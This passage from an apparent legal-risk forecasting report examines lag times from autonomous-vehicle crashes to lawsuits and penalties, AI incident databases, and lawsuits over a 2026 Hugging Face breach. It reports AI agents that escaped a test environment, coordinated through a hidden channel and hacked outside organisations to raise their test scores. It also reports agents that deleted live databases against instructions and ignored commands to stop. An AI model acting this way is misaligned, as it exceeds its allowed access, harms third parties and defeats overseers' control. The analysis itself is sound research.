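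The difference matters in court because the maker of a Level 2 system can blame the driver. A coding assistant that waits for its user to approve each command is similar to Level 2, while an agent that runs unattended overnight is closer to full automation.

### The first injury suit

On 7 December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors (GM) was testing in San Francisco collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. He said the car began to change lanes, then swerved back into him. GM told California regulators that Nilsson had just ridden between two lanes of cars, brushed the side of the Bolt and fallen over, according to Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018).

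Nilsson sued GM for negligence on 22 January 2018, 46 days after the crash. Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* describes the suit as possibly the first of its kind, and Law360's *Nilsson v. General Motors LLC* (2018) calls it the first known. The two sides told the court on 30 May that they had settled, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. GM admitted no fault, and no judge ruled on whether the software had driven carelessly.

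The adoption lag in this case is negative, because Nilsson sued more than four years before Cruise, GM's self-driving unit, began charging passengers for driverless rides in 2022. A forecaster who counted from the commercial launch would have missed the first suit. The first suit over an AI agent could also come before the agent is sold, because developers test agents on systems connected to the internet before selling them.

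### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The car was driving itself, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel as a backup. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't recognize what she was or that she was moving into its path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to step in. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program.

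Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The criminal case took much longer. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

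In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, agreed that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

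The Tempe case suggests that a person whose job is to supervise an agent may be easier to prosecute than the company that designed the job. It is a weaker guide to cases involving unsupervised agents. If one of those agents breaks into a computer, there may be no supervisor like Vasquez to charge, and prosecutors would have to charge the company or drop the matter.

### What Cruise told officials

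At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

On a video call with NHTSA the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical problem kept the part showing the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon and a second report on 11 October also left out the dragging. Cruise first included it in an updated report on 3 November.

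Cruise also gave an incomplete account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. On 3 October, a Cruise employee told a commission analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately. According to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the agency's enforcement staff demanded the video on 5 October and received it in full on 19 October. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

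Three penalties followed in 2024, all for Cruise's reporting rather than its driving. Cruise offered to pay the state $75,000, but the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500. Cruise agreed to the higher figure, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years if Cruise complies with its terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

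The three authorities had to prove different things. The state commission's rule covers anyone who misleads it by omitting essential facts, even by accident. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the reports, but the violation was filing a report without the required details. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with intending to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and Cruise admitted the charge.

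NHTSA had received a full copy of the video on 3 October, before Cruise filed its first written report, but the company was still penalized. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving a regulator several gigabytes of logs with a summary that omits the worst event in them.

The fines totalled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian, according to SFist (2024). Officials responded to the car's behaviour with measures other than fines. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled all 950 to update the software, as Newsday reports. Losing the permits almost certainly cost Cruise far more than the fines. American authorities have no comparable permit to take away from an AI agent's developer, although the European Commission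 can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market.

Penalties for misleading officials could also come early for AI agents, because they avoid the problem of intent that Paul Ohm raised about hacking laws. A company may not have intended anything its agents did, but people decide what it tells the authorities afterwards. These penalties require a duty to report or an official inquiry. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, and the Commission can fine a model provider for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. But someone must also have given such an answer, and companies that have studied the Cruise case will probably be more careful.

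### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) calls it the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident. Two state juries in California had found in Tesla's favour in 2023.

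According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for and did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. They didn't have to explain how the software made its decisions. Similar arguments would work against an agent that had access to systems it didn't need, or whose developer assumed that users would read every action before approving it.

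It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most American states a driver who was 67% to blame would collect nothing. A customer who ignores an AI agent's warnings could lose a claim for the same reason, but a company whose servers the agent attacks usually would not.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but it isn't final because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argued in a July brief that punitive damages are wrong when a carmaker met industry standards, worked to reduce the risk and was less to blame than the driver. It cited a Florida appeals court ruling that rejected such damages against Tesla on similar facts. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama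 and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The foundation's fallback position is that punitive damages should be no larger than the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

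Verdicts like this are rare partly because Tesla usually settles. In April 2024 it settled a suit over a 2018 death the day before the trial, according to Fortune (2024). It has settled more of its pending cases since the Miami verdict, including one in September 2026 over a crash into a fire engine, according to a Chinese news report, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026). A large first verdict can therefore delay a second. Contracts keep other claims out of court. Under Waymo's terms, account holders must take injury claims to private arbitration, according to Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, but a pedestrian who never signed up can sue. The first public lawsuits over AI agents may likewise come disproportionately from people who weren't customers.

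| Incident | Legal step and date | Incident lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, December 2017 | Negligence suit, January 2018 | 46 days |
| Nilsson | Settlement, May 2018 | Just under 6 months |
| Tempe, March 2018 | Settlement with the family, March 2018 | Within 11 days |
| Tempe | Charge against the backup driver, September 2020 | 30 months |
| Tempe | Guilty plea, July 2023 | 64 months |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Permit suspension, October 2023 | 22 days |
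| Cruise | State penalty, June 2024 | 9 months |
| Cruise | NHTSA penalty, September 2024 | 12 months |
| Cruise | Criminal fine, November 2024 | 13 months |
| Benavides, April 2019 | Lawsuit, 2021 | About 2 years |
| Benavides | Verdict, August 2025 | 75 months |

Cruise was penalized in less than the two years typical of algorithmic trading cases, and about as quickly as Knight Capital. Both companies had a conspicuous accident and a regulator that already supervised them. The contested verdict took more than six years, even though nobody disputed that the crash happened.

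### How long new digital laws took

Each rule lag in the next table ends at the first significant penalty, not counting small early fines. For the last two laws, no such penalty had been observed by the last date for which their enforcement record is reasonably clear, so their lags are censored at that date.

| Law | Clock starts | First significant penalty | Rule lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection) | 25 May 2018, when its duties began to apply | Google, €50 million, 21 January 2019 | 8 months |
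| Digital Markets Act (EU) | 7 March 2024, when the first designated companies had to comply | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 13.5 months |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | 1 July 2020, when the attorney general could enforce it | Sephora, $1.2 million settlement, 24 August 2022 | 26 months |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | 25 August 2023, when the first designated platforms had to comply | X, €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 27 months |
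| New York City's hiring-algorithm law | 5 July 2023, when enforcement began | None known by December 2025 | More than 28 months |
| California's bot disclosure law | 1 July 2019, when it took effect | None known by January 2026 | More than 78 months |

These lags could reasonably be measured from other dates. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest online platforms, entered into force in November 2022. Counting from then more than doubles its lag, to almost 30 months. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) dates X's strictest duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online content and transparency, to X's designation in April 2023. That would make the lag 31 months, but the law gave designated platforms four months to comply. California's privacy duties began in January 2020, six months before the attorney general could enforce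 them.

The size threshold matters too. A Portuguese hospital received a €400,000 fine under the GDPR in 2018, months before Google's.

In three of the four regimes that have imposed penalties, the first significant case was largely about transparency. France penalised Google for giving users unclear information and failing to get valid consent to personalised adverts. Sephora hadn't told customers that it was selling their data, and it ignored browser signals asking it to stop. X's paid "blue checkmark" misled users, its archive of adverts was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The first cases under the fourth regime, the DMA, were about conduct. Apple stopped app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta didn't give users a proper choice of a service that used less of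 their data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*).

### Why the lags differ

France's regulator was quick partly because it had already been enforcing data-protection law for four decades, and campaign groups filed complaints against Google within days of the GDPR taking effect. Its staff could check most of the evidence by setting up an Android phone and reading what Google showed them. The regulator also found that Google's Irish office didn't yet make the relevant decisions, which let it avoid the GDPR's usual procedure for cross-border cases and keep the case from going to Ireland. Sending it there could have added years, as Ireland's inquiry into Tinder took almost seven.

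California's attorney general had to give companies 30 days to fix an alleged violation before taking them to court. Many did, so the law was changing behaviour before it produced any penalty. The first public case was against Sephora, which failed to fix its violations in time.

The Commission opened its first DMA investigations 18 days after the duties began and formal DSA proceedings against X after 115 days. By 6 December 2026, the equivalent period under the AI Act had already lasted longer than either. Most of the delay came after the cases were opened. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and consider its reply. LexisNexis' *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for non-compliance* (2025) dates the preliminary view in the DMA cases to July 2024, almost ten months before the fines. The DMA sets a target of deciding a case within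 12 months of opening it, which the Commission missed by about a month. The DSA has no such target, and X's case took almost two years. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives its opening date as 18 December 2023.

Politics may have added to the delay. Fortune (2025) reported that the DMA fines risked angering President Trump while the EU was trying to negotiate relief from American tariffs. *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (EDRi, 2025) welcomed that fine as coming despite political pressure. Neither source shows whether the pressure delayed the fines, or by how long. It didn't prevent them, but a forecaster should allow for the possibility that a finished decision might be held until after a trade negotiation.

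An authority that waits for complaints can miss violations, as happened with New York City's law on hiring software. Employers that use software to screen candidates must have it audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. A rejected applicant often can't tell that software was involved. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city could impose fines but lacked staff who knew what to look for.

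The Cruise case shows how a visible incident can shorten the wait for a penalty. NHTSA penalized Cruise 39 months after issuing its reporting order, but 12 months after the crash. The 12-month interval is the better guide to how quickly a regulator acts once it has something to investigate.

The median lag of the four penalised laws is about 20 months, and including the two censored ones raises it to between 26 and 27. Six laws are too few for a precise estimate, and the four with penalties are on the list partly because they are famous. Some laws that have produced no fines do not belong in the calculation. Illinois has regulated AI analysis of video job interviews since 2020, but its statute sets no penalty and names no enforcer, so the absence of fines there does not show how long a regulator takes to act.

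## What AI incident records show about agents

The trading, lending and driving cases show how long legal action takes, but they are little help in estimating how often harm leads to it. That estimate requires a count of harmful incidents. Several public databases collect AI failures, but while they are good for finding examples, they are much worse for counting incidents, especially those involving agents.

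### What goes into the public databases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what to add. Its guide for editors, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry may record an unproven allegation. Editors give each incident a number and file all reports about it together. By mid-November 2026, the numbers had reached 1828.

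The database is growing faster than a year ago. *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's lead editor (Atherton, 2025), lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. The editors added about 60 a month between August and mid-November 2026.

The OECD runs a much larger monitor, which uses software to group news articles into events and label them. An event is an incident if AI led directly or indirectly to certain kinds of harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. In April 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while AIID held 1,460 incidents. A later version, which includes events from mid-September, listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards combined.

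Two other records add less than they seem to. AIAAIC's curators compile entries by hand from public sources, but they also include controversies and cases involving ordinary algorithms rather than AI. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from AIID and uses language models to label them by severity, cause and type of risk, so adding the two totals counts the same events twice.

The severity labels in incident records are also less reliable than they look. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts separately rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models did at least as well as the experts, but the experts' own agreement was low. A forecast about "serious" AI incidents could come out differently depending on who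 rated them.

### Separating agents from other AI

In his roundup for May to July 2026, Atherton puts 11 of 148 new incidents in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. One is clearly a loss-of-control incident: an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop. But the group also includes ransomware that criminals ran with a language model, and a security firm's AI-assisted report that allegedly got a company's web domains blocked. Anyone who wanted to count only the incidents in which agents acted outside their limits would have to read all 11.

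The OECD's monitor uses software to label systems by autonomy, but the label isn't much use for finding agents. In an entry about a lawsuit over teenagers' mental health, the systems that recommend posts on Meta's social networks are labeled "high-action autonomy", so a search for highly autonomous systems would bring up social media feeds.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue incidents specifically involving AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. A curator labelled each record by what the system did, how the event became public, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. A second person checked the labels but could see the curator's choices,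 so there is no independent measure of the labels' reliability. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

Most of the 487 records are a poor basis for forecasting lawsuits. In 285 of them, researchers were demonstrating an attack or privately reporting a weakness, and only five of those involved real harm. In others, someone attacked the AI system or acted on its bad advice.

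The records most relevant to liability are the 77 in which an agent acted without being prompted by an attacker and someone was harmed as a result. Of these, 43 involve physical machines such as vehicles and robots, whose legal history is already well known. The other 34 involve the kind of AI agent this forecast covers. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

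| Record | What enters | Who classifies it | Can agents be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms, open to public submission | Human editors | Partly, through optional labels |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software | Not reliably |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Human curators | No dedicated field |
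| MIT tracker | AIID's reports | Language models | No dedicated field |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures about agents | A curator and a reviewer | Yes |

### Why the counts can't be read as rates

The topics editors take an interest in affect the numbers. About 15 of AIID's 148 new incidents concern AI-made images and videos in Kosovan politics, which is more than all those in the agent group. Atherton says he searched for earlier reports after noticing some about Kosovo's election, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The agent registry has a similar problem, because one security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted.

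Publicity can also make a risk look bigger than it is. In those 336 records, somebody suffered harm in 54% of the cases involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants. But most of the records about assistants come from researchers who found a weakness before anyone was hurt, while most of those about fully autonomous systems come from real accidents and attacks. Kumar and colleagues say the roughly sevenfold difference doesn't show an effect of autonomy.

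Duplicates are common too. Of the 602 candidates for the registry, 115 were repeats. The OECD's monitor has one entry for *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) and another from September about breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and the two seem to overlap. Entries can also undercount harms by grouping many separate ones together. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single OECD entry, although multiple developers reported losses and each could have a claim.

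Companies' silence probably matters more than any of these. In a report carried by Calcalist, people familiar with OpenAI's investigation described earlier containment incidents that nobody had made public. Victims who report an incident may also leave out information a claimant would need. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents run by a testing firm had attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but it didn't name the models or their developers because it hadn't verified which were involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public records also omit agents' reasoning and browsing histories, which are often the best evidence of what went wrong.

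Growth in the incident databases is weak evidence that agents are becoming more dangerous. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had overtaken 2024 by October. Over those years, far more people started using AI and far more journalists started writing about it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Extrapolating the yearly totals would therefore mostly predict how much people will write about AI. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past totals also change, because editors keep adding old events.

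### What developers have counted

Unlike the databases, AI developers have records of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a July 2026 review of 141,006 runs of the company's cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. The review found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. That is a rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, but with only three events, a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

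Even this rate depends on how one counts. Four runs attacked the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs instead of incidents gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and reported no other case of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July rate, though Claude's behaviour hadn't changed. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they weren't independent and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests.

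The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's suit in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure has no denominator, so it can't be converted to a rate. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether most of the incidents were serious break-ins or minor breaches of test rules.

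The European figure is even less well supported. Faisal reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen cited more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents across the leading labs in 2026, but doesn't link to a Commission document or say which incidents she meant.

| Count | What it counts | Out of how many? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Anthropic, July) | Break-ins to outside organisations | 141,006 evaluation runs |
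| 4 (Anthropic, after a wider search) | The same | About 481 million transcripts |
| More than 80 (OpenAI, according to California) | Losses of control during testing | Unknown |
| More than 20 (the Commission, according to Faisal) | Documented losses of control at all the leading labs | Unknown |

OpenAI's figure alone is about four times the Commission's figure for the whole industry, so they can't be counts of the same thing. Anthropic counted only break-ins, so the figures also don't show that OpenAI's agents are 20 times as dangerous as Anthropic's. In October, Anthropic disclosed other incidents, including one in which Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. A company that searches harder for incidents will also find more, and shouldn't be judged more harshly for doing so.

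The developers' counts can't fill the gaps in the public databases either, because most of those counts come from testing. MIT classes only 2% of the incidents in its tracker as occurring before a product's release.

Anthropic's review gives some idea of how much harm goes unnoticed. When Anthropic published the July findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. A company can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about, so without the review these incidents would almost certainly never have led to a legal claim.

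### PocketOS, an ordinary commercial accident

Most harm from agents will probably look more like what happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software, than like a break-in. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, was working in a test version of the company's systems. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds.

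The founder, Jer Crane, described the disruption in a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, then restored it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* adds that Railway extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", while the AI Incident Database mentions the recovery, so a damages estimate based on the OECD's entry alone would be too high.

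In the 226 days to 6 December, no lawsuit or enforcement action over the PocketOS deletion became publicly known. Businesses usually have years to sue, so PocketOS is another censored observation.

Nobody has sued, and the reasons are fairly clear. The data was recovered, so the remaining loss was mostly a day or so of disrupted business. A negligence claim for such a purely financial loss would be hard to win, and software contracts commonly limit what a customer can claim. PocketOS was also the deployer, so its own customers could have sued it. If it had sued Cursor or Anthropic, they would have asked why the agent had access to live data. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke PocketOS's written rules but never exceeded the access it had. That makes it harder to put all the blame on the developer.

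A private refund or settlement would leave no public record, so the absence of a lawsuit doesn't prove that nobody paid. But Railway changed its product within days without a court order, and PocketOS had little left to gain from suing.

### How many incidents become legal actions

The 34 harmful failures in the agent registry are a reasonable starting point for a base rate, meaning how often an event has occurred among similar past cases. The breach of Hugging Face is the only failure of this kind publicly known to have led to a lawsuit of its own. That makes the base rate of lawsuits about 3%, whether the breach is already among the 34 or has to be added as a 35th.

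One lawsuit from 34 harmful incidents gives a standard 95% interval of about 0.1% to 15% for the share of harmful incidents that lead to a claim, or roughly one in a thousand to one in seven. A single lawsuit would have been surprisingly many at the bottom of that range and surprisingly few at the top.

The breach of Hugging Face arguably shouldn't count towards a rate for ordinary accidents, because it was famous and involved hundreds of agents. Excluding it leaves 33 incidents and no known claims. The risk of a claim could still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could be.

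Suppose each incident independently has the same chance *p* of leading to a claim. The chance of seeing no claims in *n* incidents is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because at any higher *p*, seeing no claims would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than a few dozen incidents, this is very close to 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

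| Incidents with no claim | Upper bound by the 3/*n* shortcut | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 100%, so meaningless | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 33 | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from PocketOS alone about how often ordinary agent failures lead to a claim. All 33 incidents together suggest that the rate is below about 9%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 harmful incidents with no claims.

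These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the data, some of which make the rate look too low. Nobody has published a check of all 34 incidents against court records, and two overlooked small claims would triple the estimate to 9%. Many of the incidents are also recent. Benavides Leon's family took about two years to sue Tesla, so some claims over agent failures in 2025 may not have reached a court yet.

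Unreported incidents have the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. If only one harmful failure in ten becomes public and the hidden ones never lead to claims, a 3% rate among public incidents is 0.3% among all of them. Nobody knows the real proportion, but most companies probably don't announce that their agent has deleted something. The 3% figure is therefore best used for incidents that have already made the news. For agent failures that haven't, a rate well below 1% seems more realistic.

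Using AIID's whole collection to get a larger sample would be a mistake. At least four of the 148 incidents in the May to July batch entered the database because courts had sanctioned lawyers for citing false material that an AI had apparently produced. Including incidents that were recorded because of legal action would inflate the claim rate. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents using 9,705 news articles from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, describes a related bias. Lawsuits and settlements are more likely to make the news than quiet repairs, so legal action looks more common in press records than it is.

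A single lawsuit can also rest on many incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for several nonprofits against five AI companies, cites the breach of Hugging Face, the false tip in Philadelphia and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, among others. A forecaster who counts every incident mentioned in a complaint could report several times as many "incidents that led to legal action" with no increase in lawsuits. When predicting the number of court cases, it is safer to count each lawsuit once and link it to its main incident.

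### What reporting duties will add

Mandatory reporting could eventually fix some of these problems, but the duties now in force cover only part of the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

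PocketOS's lost database wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident, and many break-ins by agents might not either. This may be partly why California's attorney general has had to subpoena OpenAI about its incidents. From 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish anonymised annual summaries, which will be worth reading but will probably cover few incidents.

The EU's reporting duty is somewhat broader. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A small company's 30-hour outage probably wouldn't qualify either.

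These reports go to the authorities, not the public, so they may help enforcers more than outside forecasters. EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that in August the Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information about security and safety from leading developers. By October the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny.

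A regulator that learns of an incident this way doesn't need a victim to notice it first. The duties should therefore make enforcement actions against large developers more likely, relative to private lawsuits, than the 3% figure implies. They will help much less when the agent of a shop or a small software firm makes a mistake that is expensive for its customers. Recorded incidents will also rise as companies learn what they have to report, even if their agents behave no worse.

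## Legal actions after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The estimate that about 3% of publicly known agent failures lead to a lawsuit is based on one event, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. By 6 December 2026, the break-in had led to two lawsuits, one by a nonprofit and one by the State of California, and to questions from regulators in Washington and Brussels.

### The breach

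In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an experimental model could hack. It ran the model as many agents in a closed environment, without the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out dangerous cyberattacks. The agents got out, and on 10 and 11 July, according to Bot Mutiny, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained confidential information. OpenAI and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the breach on 26 August.

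About 1,200 agents had been communicating through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) takes these figures from the nonprofit's complaint, which draws on both reports. The agents were apparently looking for data that would help them score better in the test. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

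*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents at the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, a German site called DseWiki and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California alleges that some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Any of these organisations might have a claim, so more lawsuits could follow even without another incident.

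### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, almost six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, though news reports about the breach often mention the lawsuit. It concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous, and that minors became addicted to a tool that imitates compassion to collect their data. It also wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

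Florida's complaint against OpenAI has ten counts. The grounds include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants the court to limit how OpenAI collects minors' data and to stop the company from describing ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

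The confusion with the breach probably comes from Florida's next step, a request on 28 September for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a request to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, describes a narrower request to stop it from developing models without independent oversight. Either order would be drastic, but it would come in a case about a chatbot, so it should count as "the first court order over an AI agent" only if the judge relied on what agents had done.

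### LASST's suit and its standing problem

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. According to Constantin, CNBC described the lawsuit as apparently the first public case in which a plaintiff seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue directly under that law, and LASST did not own or lease Hugging Face's computers or data. It therefore relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. LASST also argues that it is unfair in itself for OpenAI to make other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

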